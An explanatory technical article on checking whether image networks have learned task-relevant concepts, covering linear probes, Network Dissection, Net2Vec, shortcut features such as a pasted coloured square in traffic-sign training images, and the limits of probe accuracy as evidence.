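# Checking whether a trained model has learned the concepts its task requires, with activation analysis and decision trees

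## What does it mean for a model to have learned the concepts of its task?

Concept-based analysis of neural networks is a branch of explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Researchers examine a trained network for the properties a person would use to do the same task, such as wheels and windows for recognising cars, or empty and occupied squares for playing a board game.

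A network can score well on a test without having learned the concepts of its task, because it can use any feature that accompanies the right answer in its data, including features that have nothing to do with the task. One image-recognition system from 2017 identified horses by a copyright tag that appeared on the horse pictures. Such a feature is usually called a shortcut, which *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) defines as a spurious rule that holds in the training data but fails in the real world. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same shortcut, so the score stays high until the system is given images from a different source.

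Researchers can look for the problem inside the network in two ways. One is to search the network's internal numbers for the concepts that a correct solution needs. The other is to draw a decision tree that shows how those concepts, or individual parts of the network, combine into a decision.

### Networks, probes and trees

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes the numbers output by the layer before it, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the final outputs match the labels in a set of examples. The number a unit outputs for a given input is its activation. A layer's activations form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

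Image networks often contain convolutional layers. Each unit of such a layer, called a filter, computes an activation from a small patch, and the network applies the same filter at every position in the image. This produces a map of activations, which are high wherever the patch matches the filter's pattern.

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of the field, defines a concept as any notion that people can describe in natural language and attach to an input as a label. For images, this includes objects and their parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the interesting concepts never appear in the network's output. For example, a pedestrian detector does not report legs, though it presumably needs something like the concept of a leg.

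To find out whether a concept is present in the activations, researchers train a probe. They assemble a concept dataset (images with labels such as "octagon" and "no octagon"), run it through the network, record the activations at one layer, and fit a small model that predicts the label from those activations. The network's own weights stay fixed. The usual probe is linear. For an activation vector v it computes

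p = σ(w · v + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b a learned constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe reports the concept when p exceeds a threshold. Geometrically, it cuts the activation space in two with a flat boundary, and w points across the boundary to the side where the concept is present, which is why w bears the name "concept vector". Net2Vec, a method from 2018, fits such a vector to the filters of a convolutional layer and can also show where in the image the concept sits.

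A decision tree is a flow chart of questions. In a tree for identifying stop signs, the first question might be whether the sign is octagonal. If it isn't, it is not a stop sign. If it is, the next question is whether it is red. Anyone can follow the route from the first question to the answer. Researchers train a surrogate tree to reproduce a network's outputs, hoping to learn something about the network's route to an answer from the tree's.

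### A stop sign in two rules

Take a network that looks at photographs of traffic signs and names the sign. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, express what such a network ought to respect as logical rules over concepts. Two of them will serve as the running example:

- Sufficient condition: red ∧ octagonal ⇒ stop sign. If a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign.
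- Necessary condition: ¬octagonal ⇒ ¬stop sign. If a sign is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign.

An implication fails only when its left side is true and its right side is false. A network violates the sufficient condition if it classifies a red octagon as a speed limit sign, and the necessary condition if it classifies a red circle as a stop sign. The two conditions together are weaker than they look because neither restricts how the network classifies a blue octagon. A network that ignores colour and classifies every octagon as a stop sign satisfies both.

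In their experiments, Dankworth and colleagues used a stricter condition, under which a sign is a stop sign exactly when it is octagonal, is red and has the STOP lettering. A red octagon without lettering is then not a stop sign, which contradicts the simpler sufficient condition. This conflict does not arise on the road, because only one kind of sign is octagonal, so it is impossible to determine from real photographs which of the two conditions a network follows.

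### Where the list of required concepts comes from

Someone has to decide that "octagonal" belongs on the list of concepts the task requires. Tasks vary greatly in how firmly anyone can say that a correct solution depends on a given concept.

In a board game, the rules determine which concepts the task requires. Whether a move in Othello is legal depends on which squares are empty and who holds the others, so a network that reliably predicts legal moves needs that information in some form. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses such a network and notes that the natural encoding of a square is often "mine or theirs" rather than "black or white". The rules therefore don't determine which labels a probe should have.

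Researchers get similar certainty from images they construct themselves. *Cause and Effect* (2021) uses handwritten digits coloured so that one set of colours, a shade of blue and a shade of red, goes with the digit one and no other. The colours are a necessary condition for "one" by design, so anyone testing a method on these images knows what it should find. Even for ordinary handwritten digits, deciding which concepts are required takes judgement. Dankworth and colleagues' rule list, for example, has two rules for the digit seven, one with a crossing stroke and one without, presumably because people write it both ways.

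In medicine and driving, the list of concepts comes from experts. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a section of the Virginia driving code that forbids following another vehicle too closely. It encodes part of that section as the requirement that the network shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. Ten metres is less than the shortest distance the law's timing rule allows, so every breach of the requirement is also a breach of the law. A network could still satisfy the requirement and drive illegally, because the requirement only rules out acceleration and does not make the car brake. Experts can write partial conditions like this one, but they cannot write down the complete target, which is much of the reason for training a network.

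A sensible rule can also disagree with the data. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reduces driving scenes to six concepts. Under its rule, the car may drive on if there is no red light, pedestrian, rider or vehicle ahead, and there is either a green light or a clear path. Otherwise it must stop. This rule agrees with the dataset's own labels 97.1% of the time, so a network that reproduced the labels perfectly would break the rule in about 3% of cases. We couldn't tell from that figure alone whether the rule or the labels were wrong.

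It is also hard to define a concept such as an octagon in terms of pixels. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) considers the requirement that a car slow down as soon as a stop sign appears in its camera. It trains a second network to recognise stop signs rather than stating in logic every position, shape and colour the sign might take. Concept datasets use labelled examples in place of a definition, so any faults in the labels carry over into the check.

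### Four claims

Suppose someone reports that the sign network "has learned the concept octagonal". That could mean any of the following.

1. Readable: a probe can tell from the activations whether the sign is octagonal.
2. Specific: the probe responds to the octagon and not to something that accompanies it, such as the lettering.
3. Used: the network's answer depends on what its activations encode about the octagon.
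4. Combined correctly: the network joins "octagonal" to "red" in the way the task demands.

Probes, including Net2Vec, test whether a concept can be read from a model's activations. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) follows common usage in taking a successful probe as evidence that the model has learned the concept. Even this modest claim needs a baseline, such as a probe on an untrained network. *FactoryBench* (2026) describes a probe that identified the type of fault in industrial machine data from a language model's activations with 49% accuracy. A probe on a network of the same design with random weights reached 52%, so the information was already in the input, and there is no sign that training added anything. In the Othello case, probes succeed on the trained network but fail on an untrained one.

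How specific a probe is depends largely on the concept dataset. Dankworth and colleagues built 7,227 artificial images that combine shape, colour and symbol freely, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign and a triangular yellow 100 km/h limit, so that an octagon no longer predicts the word STOP. Probes can also score well by memorising. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check for this in language models, a control task that gives words random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. Correlation alone does not establish what an activation represents. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cell carries information at once about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and the texture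 of a surface.

Researchers test whether a model uses a concept by removing part of its activations (ablation) or overwriting it, then checking whether the output changes. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) defines a quantity as readable if a linear probe beats chance, and as causal if an edit along the probe's direction moves the answer by more than matched control edits do. A quantity can have either property without the other. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to count shapes. In the final layers, a probe could read the total with over 90% accuracy from the patches containing objects, yet overwriting those patches left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, overwriting them did change the answer, although probes recovered the count poorly.

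Surrogate trees and tests of explicit rules check how a network combines concepts. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) shows a tree extracted from an image classifier whose questions concern the object's shape, as they should for that task. For the stop sign, a tree that answers "stop sign" if the sign is red *or* octagonal would be worrying. A network that worked this way would encode and use both concepts and satisfy the sufficient condition on every image, but it would also classify red circles as stop signs.

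Philosophers have proposed similar criteria. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, says that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps similar conditions on information and use but rejects the one about error, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. Harding's error condition still seems worth keeping for checking a network. If snow on a round sign shifts the activations to the octagon side of the boundary and the network answers "stop sign", the misrepresented shape explains the mistake. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that follows a simple procedure on nearly all inputs, and argues similarly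 that when the network departs from the procedure, an internal state that misrepresents the input helps explain the wrong label. However, none of these criteria guarantees that a network combines its concepts correctly, since the red-or-octagonal network could meet all of Harding's conditions for each concept.

### Readable octagons and a coloured square

Dankworth and colleagues separated readability from use in an experiment on real signs. They pasted a square of 5 by 5 pixels in the same place on the left side of each training image, with a different colour for each class of sign, so a network could name the sign from the square alone. They trained five network designs on these images and on the ordinary ones, and scored them on the original photographs. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

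| Network | Signs, ordinary training | Signs, training with squares | "Octagonal" probe, training with squares | "Red" probe, training with squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| M3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer | 0.92 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VGG-16 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Four of the five networks became much worse at recognising signs when the square was removed. Probes could still read "octagonal" and "red" almost perfectly, and did so on images that mix shapes, colours and symbols, so they were probably detecting the right concepts. The fifth network, M3, was unharmed, but its probe scores look just like those of the other four, so probing could not have singled it out. The drop shows that the other four networks relied heavily on the square, which is not part of what defines the sign.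 It does not prove that the octagon had no influence on their decisions, and VGG-16 evidently retained something besides the square.

Low probe scores also need careful interpretation, because failing to read a concept with a probe is weak evidence that the network lacks it. In the networks with ordinary training, probes for the numeral 30 reached F1 scores of only 0.17 to 0.44. Yet 30 and 50 signs differ only in the numeral, and a network that confused the speed limits with one another could hardly score 0.97 overall. The concept dataset guaranteed only 15 images per symbol, and a linear probe may have been too simple.

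Counting satisfied rules did no better at exposing the shortcut. On the original images, the vision transformer trained with squares recognised hardly any signs, yet it complied with 87% of the rules, compared with 83% for the ordinarily trained one. This happened because a rule counts as satisfied on every image to which it does not apply. A rule about stop signs, for example, is satisfied on most images because most show no stop sign. Dankworth and colleagues conclude that complying with the rules does not show that a network uses them. A stricter test would need images on which the concepts and the shortcut indicate different signs, such as a red octagon with the coloured square for a speed limit.

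## How does Net2Vec find a concept in a network's activations?

Net2Vec learns one weight for each filter in a layer, and these weights form the concept vector. It builds on Network Dissection, which searched for a single filter that matched the concept. Net2Vec uses the same images and threshold, and a similar score.

### One filter for each concept

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated every filter as a possible detector and searched for the concept it detected. They needed images in which people had marked where each concept was, so they merged five existing collections into a dataset called Broden ("broadly and densely labelled"). It has labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. Most labels are masks, which record for each pixel whether it belongs to the concept, but scenes and textures have only one label for the whole image. A pixel can belong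 to several concepts, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

For each filter, Bau and colleagues enlarged the activation map to the size of the image and marked the regions where the activation was in the filter's top 0.5%. They then measured how much these regions overlapped with each concept's mask, using intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. A filter counted as a detector if its best IoU exceeded 0.04, and they labeled it with the concept that had that score.

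An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels. Even the showcase detectors for houses, dogs and trains on the project page of Bau and colleagues mostly score between 0.09 and 0.29. The ranking of networks by number of detectors stayed the same under other thresholds, which supports comparisons between networks but is little evidence of whether any one filter's label is right.

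Bau and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the labels. They used AlexNet, a 2012 image network design with five convolutional layers, trained here to recognise scenes. Raters saw the image patches that most activated a filter and decided whether a phrase described them. For the fifth-layer filters that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written labels. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

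Filters in different layers responded to different kinds of concept. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found that 36 of the 57 interpretable filters in the scene network's first layer responded to colours. In the fifth layer, 114 of 194 responded to objects. The detectors also varied with the training task. A network that learned to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors, and networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on single objects. Bau and colleagues suggested that detectors emerge for the concepts that the training task requires.

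A missing detector is not a reliable sign of a missing concept, as another of their experiments shows. They applied a random rotation to the 256 activations of the fifth layer, which replaces each activation with a weighted sum of all 256 without losing any information. If the next layer first undoes the rotation, the network's outputs stay the same. Yet the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Bau and colleagues concluded that training had aligned the original filters with concepts unusually closely. The result also means that two networks with the same information and behaviour can differ fivefold in the number of concepts they appear to have.

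Finding a detector also doesn't show that it matters. *Network Dissection* measured only how well filters match concepts, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that, in this line of work, a unit's selectivity proved a poor predictor of its importance for the task.

### More concepts than filters

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argued in *Net2Vec* against searching for single filters that encode concepts, because a layer usually has far fewer filters than the number of concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene. The fifth layer of the AlexNet they examined has 256 filters, and Broden has pixel masks for 682 concepts. If the layer encoded all of them, each filter would have to encode 2.7 concepts on average. In the first layer, which has 64 filters, the average would be 10.7.

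*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out that a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others. Concepts then have to share neurons, as they do in brains. Neuroscientists once reported a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

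The argument depends on how many concepts the network encodes. A traffic-sign network may need only a few shapes, colours and symbols, and could have more filters than concepts, so counting alone cannot show whether "octagonal" has its own filter. Fong and Vedaldi therefore measured whether one filter is enough to find a concept and whether a filter responds to only one concept.

### From activations to a mask

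Net2Vec mainly studies an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object. It runs the Broden images through the network and records the activation map A_k(x) for every filter k and image x. In the fifth layer, each map has 13 × 13 = 169 positions.

Next, they gave each filter a threshold T_k, chosen so that its activation exceeds the threshold at 0.5% of all positions in all images:

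P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

A filter is "active" at a position if its activation there exceeds the filter's threshold. In the fifth layer, a filter is active at less than one position per image on average, though it may be active all over one image and nowhere in the next hundred.

To get a mask from a single filter, Fong and Vedaldi marked its active positions and enlarged the result to the size of the labelled mask. They then compared this mask, M_k(x), with the true mask for the concept, L_c(x), using a score called set IoU:

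IoU_set = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Both sums run over the images that contain the concept. For example, if the filter's mask has 6 pixels in one image, the true mask has 8, and they share 4, then together they cover 6 + 8 − 4 = 10 pixels and the IoU is 4/10 = 0.4. If a second image is added in which each mask has 2 pixels and they share none, the set IoU becomes 4/(10 + 4), or about 0.29, while the average of the two images' IoUs is 0.2. The set IoU adds up the pixels before dividing, so images with large regions count for more.

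Fong and Vedaldi chose the best filter for each concept on one set of images and reported its score on a separate validation set. This guards against picking a filter that matched the concept by luck.

The score ignores images without the concept, which affects the results. If a filter is active on washing machines as well as trains, the washing machines lower its score for "train" only when they appear in the same image as a train. *Network Dissection* also counted images that lacked the concept if they had labels of the same category.

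The threshold also limits the scores of large concepts. A filter counts as active at only 0.5% of positions, so its mask cannot cover all of a concept that fills much more than that. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of all pixels. A filter active only on that colour would score at most about 0.055. Low single-filter scores for colours, sky or walls are therefore partly a result of the method.

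### Weighting the filters

Net2Vec replaces the single filter with a weighted combination of all the filters in the layer:

M(x; w) = σ(Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k])

The term 1[...] equals 1 where filter k is active and 0 elsewhere. At each position, Net2Vec adds the weights of the active filters and applies σ to the sum, as the usual linear probe does. It labels a pixel as the concept if M is above one half, that is, if the sum is above zero. The weights are the same at every position. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, describe this as training one extra convolutional filter that covers a single position.

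Take an invented probe for "octagonal" with three filters. The first responds to blunt corners and has weight 1.5, the second responds to red surfaces and has weight 0.8, and the third responds to round edges and has weight −1.2. If two of them are active at a position, the outcome depends on the pair:

| Active filters | Sum of weights | M | Marked "octagonal"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt corners and red surface | 2.3 | 0.91 | yes |
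| Blunt corners and round edge | 0.3 | 0.57 | yes |
| Red surface and round edge | −0.4 | 0.40 | no |

A red surface alone has a sum of 0.8, so the probe marks it as octagonal too. Training could easily produce such a weight if every octagon in the concept dataset is red.

The formula also cannot mark a pixel only when two filters are active together. If their weights add up to more than zero, at least one weight is positive, and that filter alone is enough to mark the pixel. Adding a constant would fix this, but the segmentation formula, as Fong and Vedaldi print it, has none. With a constant of −2, blunt corners and a red surface together would reach 0.3, while either one alone would stay below zero.

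A more powerful probe could handle any combination, but it could also find concepts that the network itself hasn't learned. Schwalbe and colleagues give the example of a network that merely copies its input. People can see the concept in the image, so a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to find it in the copy, and we would have to credit the network with every concept we tested. A weighted sum can do little of this recognition itself. However, using one requires the assumption that a well-encoded concept has its own region in the activation space of some layer, and that a flat boundary can separate that region from the rest. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) states this assumption explicitly.

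### Training the weights

Net2Vec learns the weights for each concept from the images that contain it. Most pixels in these images are usually background. For a concept that fills 5% of the image, a probe that marked nothing at all would be right about 95% of the pixels. Fong and Vedaldi counter this by giving the concept's pixels more weight when it is small. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, appears in their paper as

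loss = −(1/N) Σ [α · M · L + (1 − α)(1 − M)(1 − L)]

Here N is the number of images, L is 1 on the concept's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and α is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept fills. If the concept fills 5% of the image on average, α is 0.95, so each concept pixel counts 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as much as a background pixel.

Fong and Vedaldi call this loss a binary cross-entropy, but their formula has M and 1 − M where a cross-entropy would have log M and log(1 − M). For a pixel that belongs to the concept, raising M from 0.01 to 0.5 improves the printed loss exactly as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.99. With logarithms, the first step improves the loss nearly six times as much as the second, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training. The missing logarithms may be a misprint, because the loss for whole-image labels in the supplement does have them.

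The segmentation probe trains only on images that contain the concept, so it learns to reject only the backgrounds that usually surround that concept. Few photographs show animals on roads, for example, so a probe for an animal has few road backgrounds to train on. Schwalbe and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds and found that Net2Vec-style probes often depended on the background and that some did worse on road scenes.

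### One label for the whole image

Scenes and textures have no masks in Broden, so Fong and Vedaldi also trained a version of the probe that only decides whether a concept occurs somewhere in the image:

f(x; w, b) = σ(b + Σ_k w_k · mean of A_k(x))

This version averages each filter's activations over all positions, without a threshold, and adds a learned constant b. Training uses equal numbers of images with and without the concept, so false alarms count against the probe. This version covers 1,189 concepts, all of Broden's except eight scenes that lacked validation images.

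Averaging discards location, so a filter that is strongly active in one corner can have the same average as one that is weakly active everywhere. But averaging also means that the rotation that removed 80% of the detectors in *Network Dissection* does not affect the probe, because rotating the weights in the same way as the activations leaves the weighted sum unchanged. The rotation can affect the segmentation version, which applies a threshold to each filter before summing the results.

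TCAV, another method from 2018, also fits a concept vector to labels for whole images, but it uses the activations at every position in the layer rather than their averages. It does not produce a mask, which is a drawback when checking whether a network detects a pedestrian's legs or the pavement under them. Partly for this reason, researchers who later examined pedestrian detectors chose to build on Net2Vec.

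### How many filters does a concept need?

Fong and Vedaldi compared the weighted combination with the best single filter in each of AlexNet's five convolutional layers. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well.

| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (682 concepts) | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
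| Whole image (1,189 concepts) | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

Fong and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* reports that combining filters raised the set IoU by up to 0.4 and whole-image accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. For colours, combinations scored up to four times as high as single filters. Some of the gain for colours is probably due to the threshold, because several filters can jointly cover an area too large for one.

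A single filter is a combination in which every other weight is zero, so the best combination can never do worse than the best filter on the training images. Where the combination did worse on the validation images, either training had missed the best weights or the weights had fitted chance patterns in a small sample. Results from the fifth layer support this explanation. There, the whole-image combination lost to a single filter for 133 concepts, of which 103 had at most 20 positive training images and only one had 100 or more.

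Tiny objects also caused problems in segmentation. An object that fills less than 1% of the image covers fewer than two of the 169 positions in the fifth layer, and the size-weighted loss becomes unstable. In a task like driving, a stop sign is small for most of the time it is in view, so a low score for "octagonal" could reflect the coarseness of the map rather than a failure to learn the concept.

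High scores on rare concepts are just as unreliable. One fifth-layer filter reached 100% accuracy on concepts including "tennis court", "vineyard" and "indoor swimming pool". Fong and Vedaldi explain that many of these concepts have only a few examples, so a single filter can separate them perfectly by chance.

Net2Vec tested how many filters a concept needs by keeping only the filters with the largest weights, positive or negative, and training new weights for them. In the fifth layer, average segmentation scores peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. With whole-image labels, scores for most kinds of concept stopped improving at around 50 filters, and scores for scenes at around 15.

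These scores depend on the probe as well as the network. Scores for materials and parts fell when more filters were available, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to unstable training. Concepts of the same kind also varied considerably. "Airplane" and "sofa" kept improving with more filters, "bird" and "cow" peaked with fewer, and "bottle" and "chair" did best with a single filter but scored poorly with any number, partly because their images came from different collections. The averages support only the conclusions that one filter is usually too few and that a small fraction of the layer is often enough.

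### Filters that serve several concepts

Fong and Vedaldi also tested whether each filter responds to only one concept. They found 13 filters in the fifth layer with a set IoU above 0.15 for more than one concept. Filter 66, for example, scored 0.21 on horses, 0.21 on sheep and 0.20 on cows. Judging by the images, it seems to respond to the torso of a farm animal. Another of the 13 matched swimming pools, aquariums and pool tables.

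Some of this sharing comes from Broden's vocabulary. One of the 13 filters serves "screen", "monitor", "tvmonitor" and "silver screen", and another serves "dotted" and "polka-dotted", which are hardly separate concepts. Filter 66 may also have a single meaning that Broden has no word for. The swimming-pool filter is different, because it isn't enough on its own to tell an aquarium from a pool table.

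Fong and Vedaldi also counted the concepts for which each filter was the best available. About 15% of the filters in the first layer were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, or at least 30 with whole-image labels. These counts are weak evidence that concepts share filters, because some filter has to rank first for each concept even if they all detect it poorly. One first-layer filter was the best for more than 40 concepts, including "henhouse" and "forklift", but its set IoU for those two was 0.0000. The 13 filters with good scores on several concepts are better evidence of sharing, although there are far fewer of them.

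### Concept vectors as embeddings

Each concept now has a vector of weights, and vectors from the same layer can be compared because they have the same length. Fong and Vedaldi treat them as embeddings, a term from language processing, where programs represent words as points in a space, with words of similar meaning close together.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

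cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The invented octagon probe has the weights (1.5, 0.8, −1.2). A second probe with weights (1, 1, −1) would have a similarity of 0.97 to it, so the two probes respond to nearly the same combination of filters. If the second were a probe for "red", that would suggest that the network or the concept dataset does not separate shape from colour.

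For real concepts, the nearest neighbours of a vector are often related to it in meaning. Adding and subtracting vectors also gives meaningful results, to some extent. Schwalbe recalls that in word embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In Net2Vec, subtracting the vector for "green" from the vector for "grass" gives a result closer to other kinds of ground, such as earth, as if the subtraction had removed the colour and left the surface.

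Fong and Vedaldi divided the 682 segmentation vectors into 50 clusters, some of which grouped related concepts. One contained dogs, cats, horses, sheep and cows together with ears, tails and fur, and another contained mountains, rocks, cliffs and badlands. But the largest cluster had more than a hundred members with little in common, including the colour black, knives, newspapers, rifles and an aircraft carrier. Many of these concepts are small or rare in Broden, so their probes were probably poor, and a poor probe's vector is weak evidence about the network. Even an accurate probe's vector can be badly aligned with the concept's own direction.

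Which concepts are neighbours also depends on how the probe was trained. The segmentation vectors for all the animals lie together, as do those for all the vehicles. The whole-image vectors for cats and dogs lie apart from those for sheep, cows and horses, and those for birds are close to those for aeroplanes. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to context, since cats and dogs appear indoors, farm animals outdoors, and birds and aeroplanes in the sky. A whole-image probe for "cow" can therefore score well partly by recognising a meadow. This is a reason to prefer masks, where they exist, when probing for a required concept such as "octagonal".

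Making masks by hand takes a lot of work, however. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a sequel to *Network Dissection*, used a separate trained network to mark the concepts in its images. More recent tools such as SemanticLens don't need hand-made concept labels.

### Typical images as well as the best ones

Researchers often illustrate a filter with the images that activate it most. Fong and Vedaldi argue that this makes filters look easier to interpret than they are, because the top images may not resemble the others that activate the filter.

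Even the images that activate a filter most can give the wrong impression of it. When Fong and Vedaldi ranked all the images by the highest activation of the best fifth-layer filter for "train", the first picture of a train came 27th. The filter scored best because its activations overlapped well with the trains in pictures of trains, and set IoU does not measure its activations in other pictures. When they ranked the images by the learned combination instead, most of the top ones showed trains or similar-looking things, such as buses.

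Net2Vec shows examples from the whole range of a probe's performance. It computes a separate IoU for each image that contains the concept, leaves out the images that score zero, sorts the rest and displays one image from each tenth of the list. A reader can then see how the probe does on a middling picture of a dog as well as on the one where it scores highest. But the omitted images are the ones where the probe missed the concept completely, and for a safety check these may be the most worth seeing. It would be easy to report their number next to the display.

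### Concepts that a weighted sum misses

Net2Vec's probe is a weighted sum of filters, so it can only find concepts that are roughly linear in the activations. Suppose one filter responds to red and another to octagons, and the concept is "mismatched sign", meaning a sign that is red or octagonal but not both. The sum must be above zero when either filter responds alone, so both weights must be positive. The sum is then even higher when both filters respond, so the probe marks an ordinary stop sign as mismatched, even though the two filters contain all the information needed to classify it correctly. Adding a constant to the sum does not fix this.

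The segmentation version also misses anything the network encodes in moderate activations, because it treats every value below the top 0.5% as zero. After a low score, it makes sense to at least try other layers, since colours and textures tend to be easier to detect in early layers and objects in later ones.

A concept can also be spread over several directions. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, trained a separate vector for every image instead of one for the whole concept dataset. They found that "car" can split into groups such as nearby and distant cars, and that the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlap. A single vector averages over such groups, and they report that 50 to 100 training images are enough for the smaller groups to disappear. In the traffic-sign case, a probe trained mostly on close-up octagons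 could score well on average and still miss the distant ones, which the car needs to recognise first.

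## When is a high concept score good evidence?

A probe's score measures how well it separates inputs that contain a concept from inputs that don't, and any difference between the two groups can raise the score. For example, suppose a concept dataset has equal numbers of images with and without wheels, and roads appear in 90% of the wheel images, since most of them show cars, and in 20% of the others. A probe that detects only roads classifies 90% of the wheel images and 80% of the others correctly, so it scores 85%, even if the network's activations don't represent wheels.

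The road is a shortcut in the concept dataset, and new test images from the same collection won't expose it.

### Horse probes that never saw a horse

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can do on such cues. They used ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet. They took the 148 objects from Broden that appear in at least 150 images and fill at least 1% of the image. For each object, they trained a linear probe on a late layer's activations, using 50 images with the object and 50 without, and tested it on 100 of each.

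They then trained a second probe for each object without any true examples. For "horse", they ran the first probe on more images without horses until it had wrongly reported a horse in 50 of them. They used these false positives in place of horse pictures and trained the second probe to separate them from ordinary images without horses. On the original test, where guessing would score 50%, the second probes averaged 74%, compared with 81% for the normal ones.

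The two concept vectors for each object were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often share a room, had a cosine of only 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a significant part of a normal probe's accuracy comes from things that appear alongside the concept.

That may overstate the role of the surroundings. The first probe selected the second probe's training images, so the second partly learned to copy the first, whatever the first responds to. If the first probe classifies a cow as a horse, it may be responding to the cow's legs and long head, which horses also have. Still, images without a horse were enough to train a passable horse probe, so an accuracy of around 80% is weak evidence that a probe has found the concept.

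### Why every training set was separable

All 148 normal probes classified their training images perfectly. This follows from the size of the activation space. A straight line can split three points in a plane in any way, unless the points lie on one line. Likewise, a flat boundary in d dimensions can split d + 1 points in any way, barring special arrangements. At the usual image size, the layer outputs about 100,000 activations per image (2,048 filters at 49 positions), and there were only 100 training images, so the probes would have fit random labels just as easily.

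When a linear probe can separate its training images perfectly, infinitely many boundaries do so, and which one it learns depends on the training algorithm. Two common algorithms produced clearly different weights. The weights also have no best size, because larger ones always make the probe more confident about images it already classifies correctly, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared only the directions of the weight vectors. If nearly all the horses stand on pastures, the training images can't show whether the probe detects horses or pastures.

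### Testing whether the probe responds to the object

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried several ways to narrow the choice. A normal probe has a separate weight for each filter at each position, and the one for "building" responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. A position-independent probe, as in Net2Vec, uses one weight per filter for all positions, which reduces the number of weights from 100,000 to 2,048. They also trained probes on object masks, also as in Net2Vec, and made mixed probes by averaging the normal vector with the mask-trained one.

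They scored each probe in three ways besides its normal accuracy:

- Hard accuracy is the accuracy on test images whose background they had replaced with a random picture that lacks the concept.
- The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's mask.
- Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe reacts to changes that leave the object in place, such as flipping the image or replacing its background.

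The formula for robustness is

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / |Δz|

where v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, and Δz is the change in the activations. R is 1 if the change is always at right angles to v and therefore leaves the probe's output alone.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% | 0.938 |
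| Normal, position-independent | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% | 0.957 |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 19.3% | 0.957 |
| Mixed, position-independent | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% | 0.968 |
| Mask-trained | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% | 0.990 |
| Mask-trained, position-independent | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% | 0.993 |

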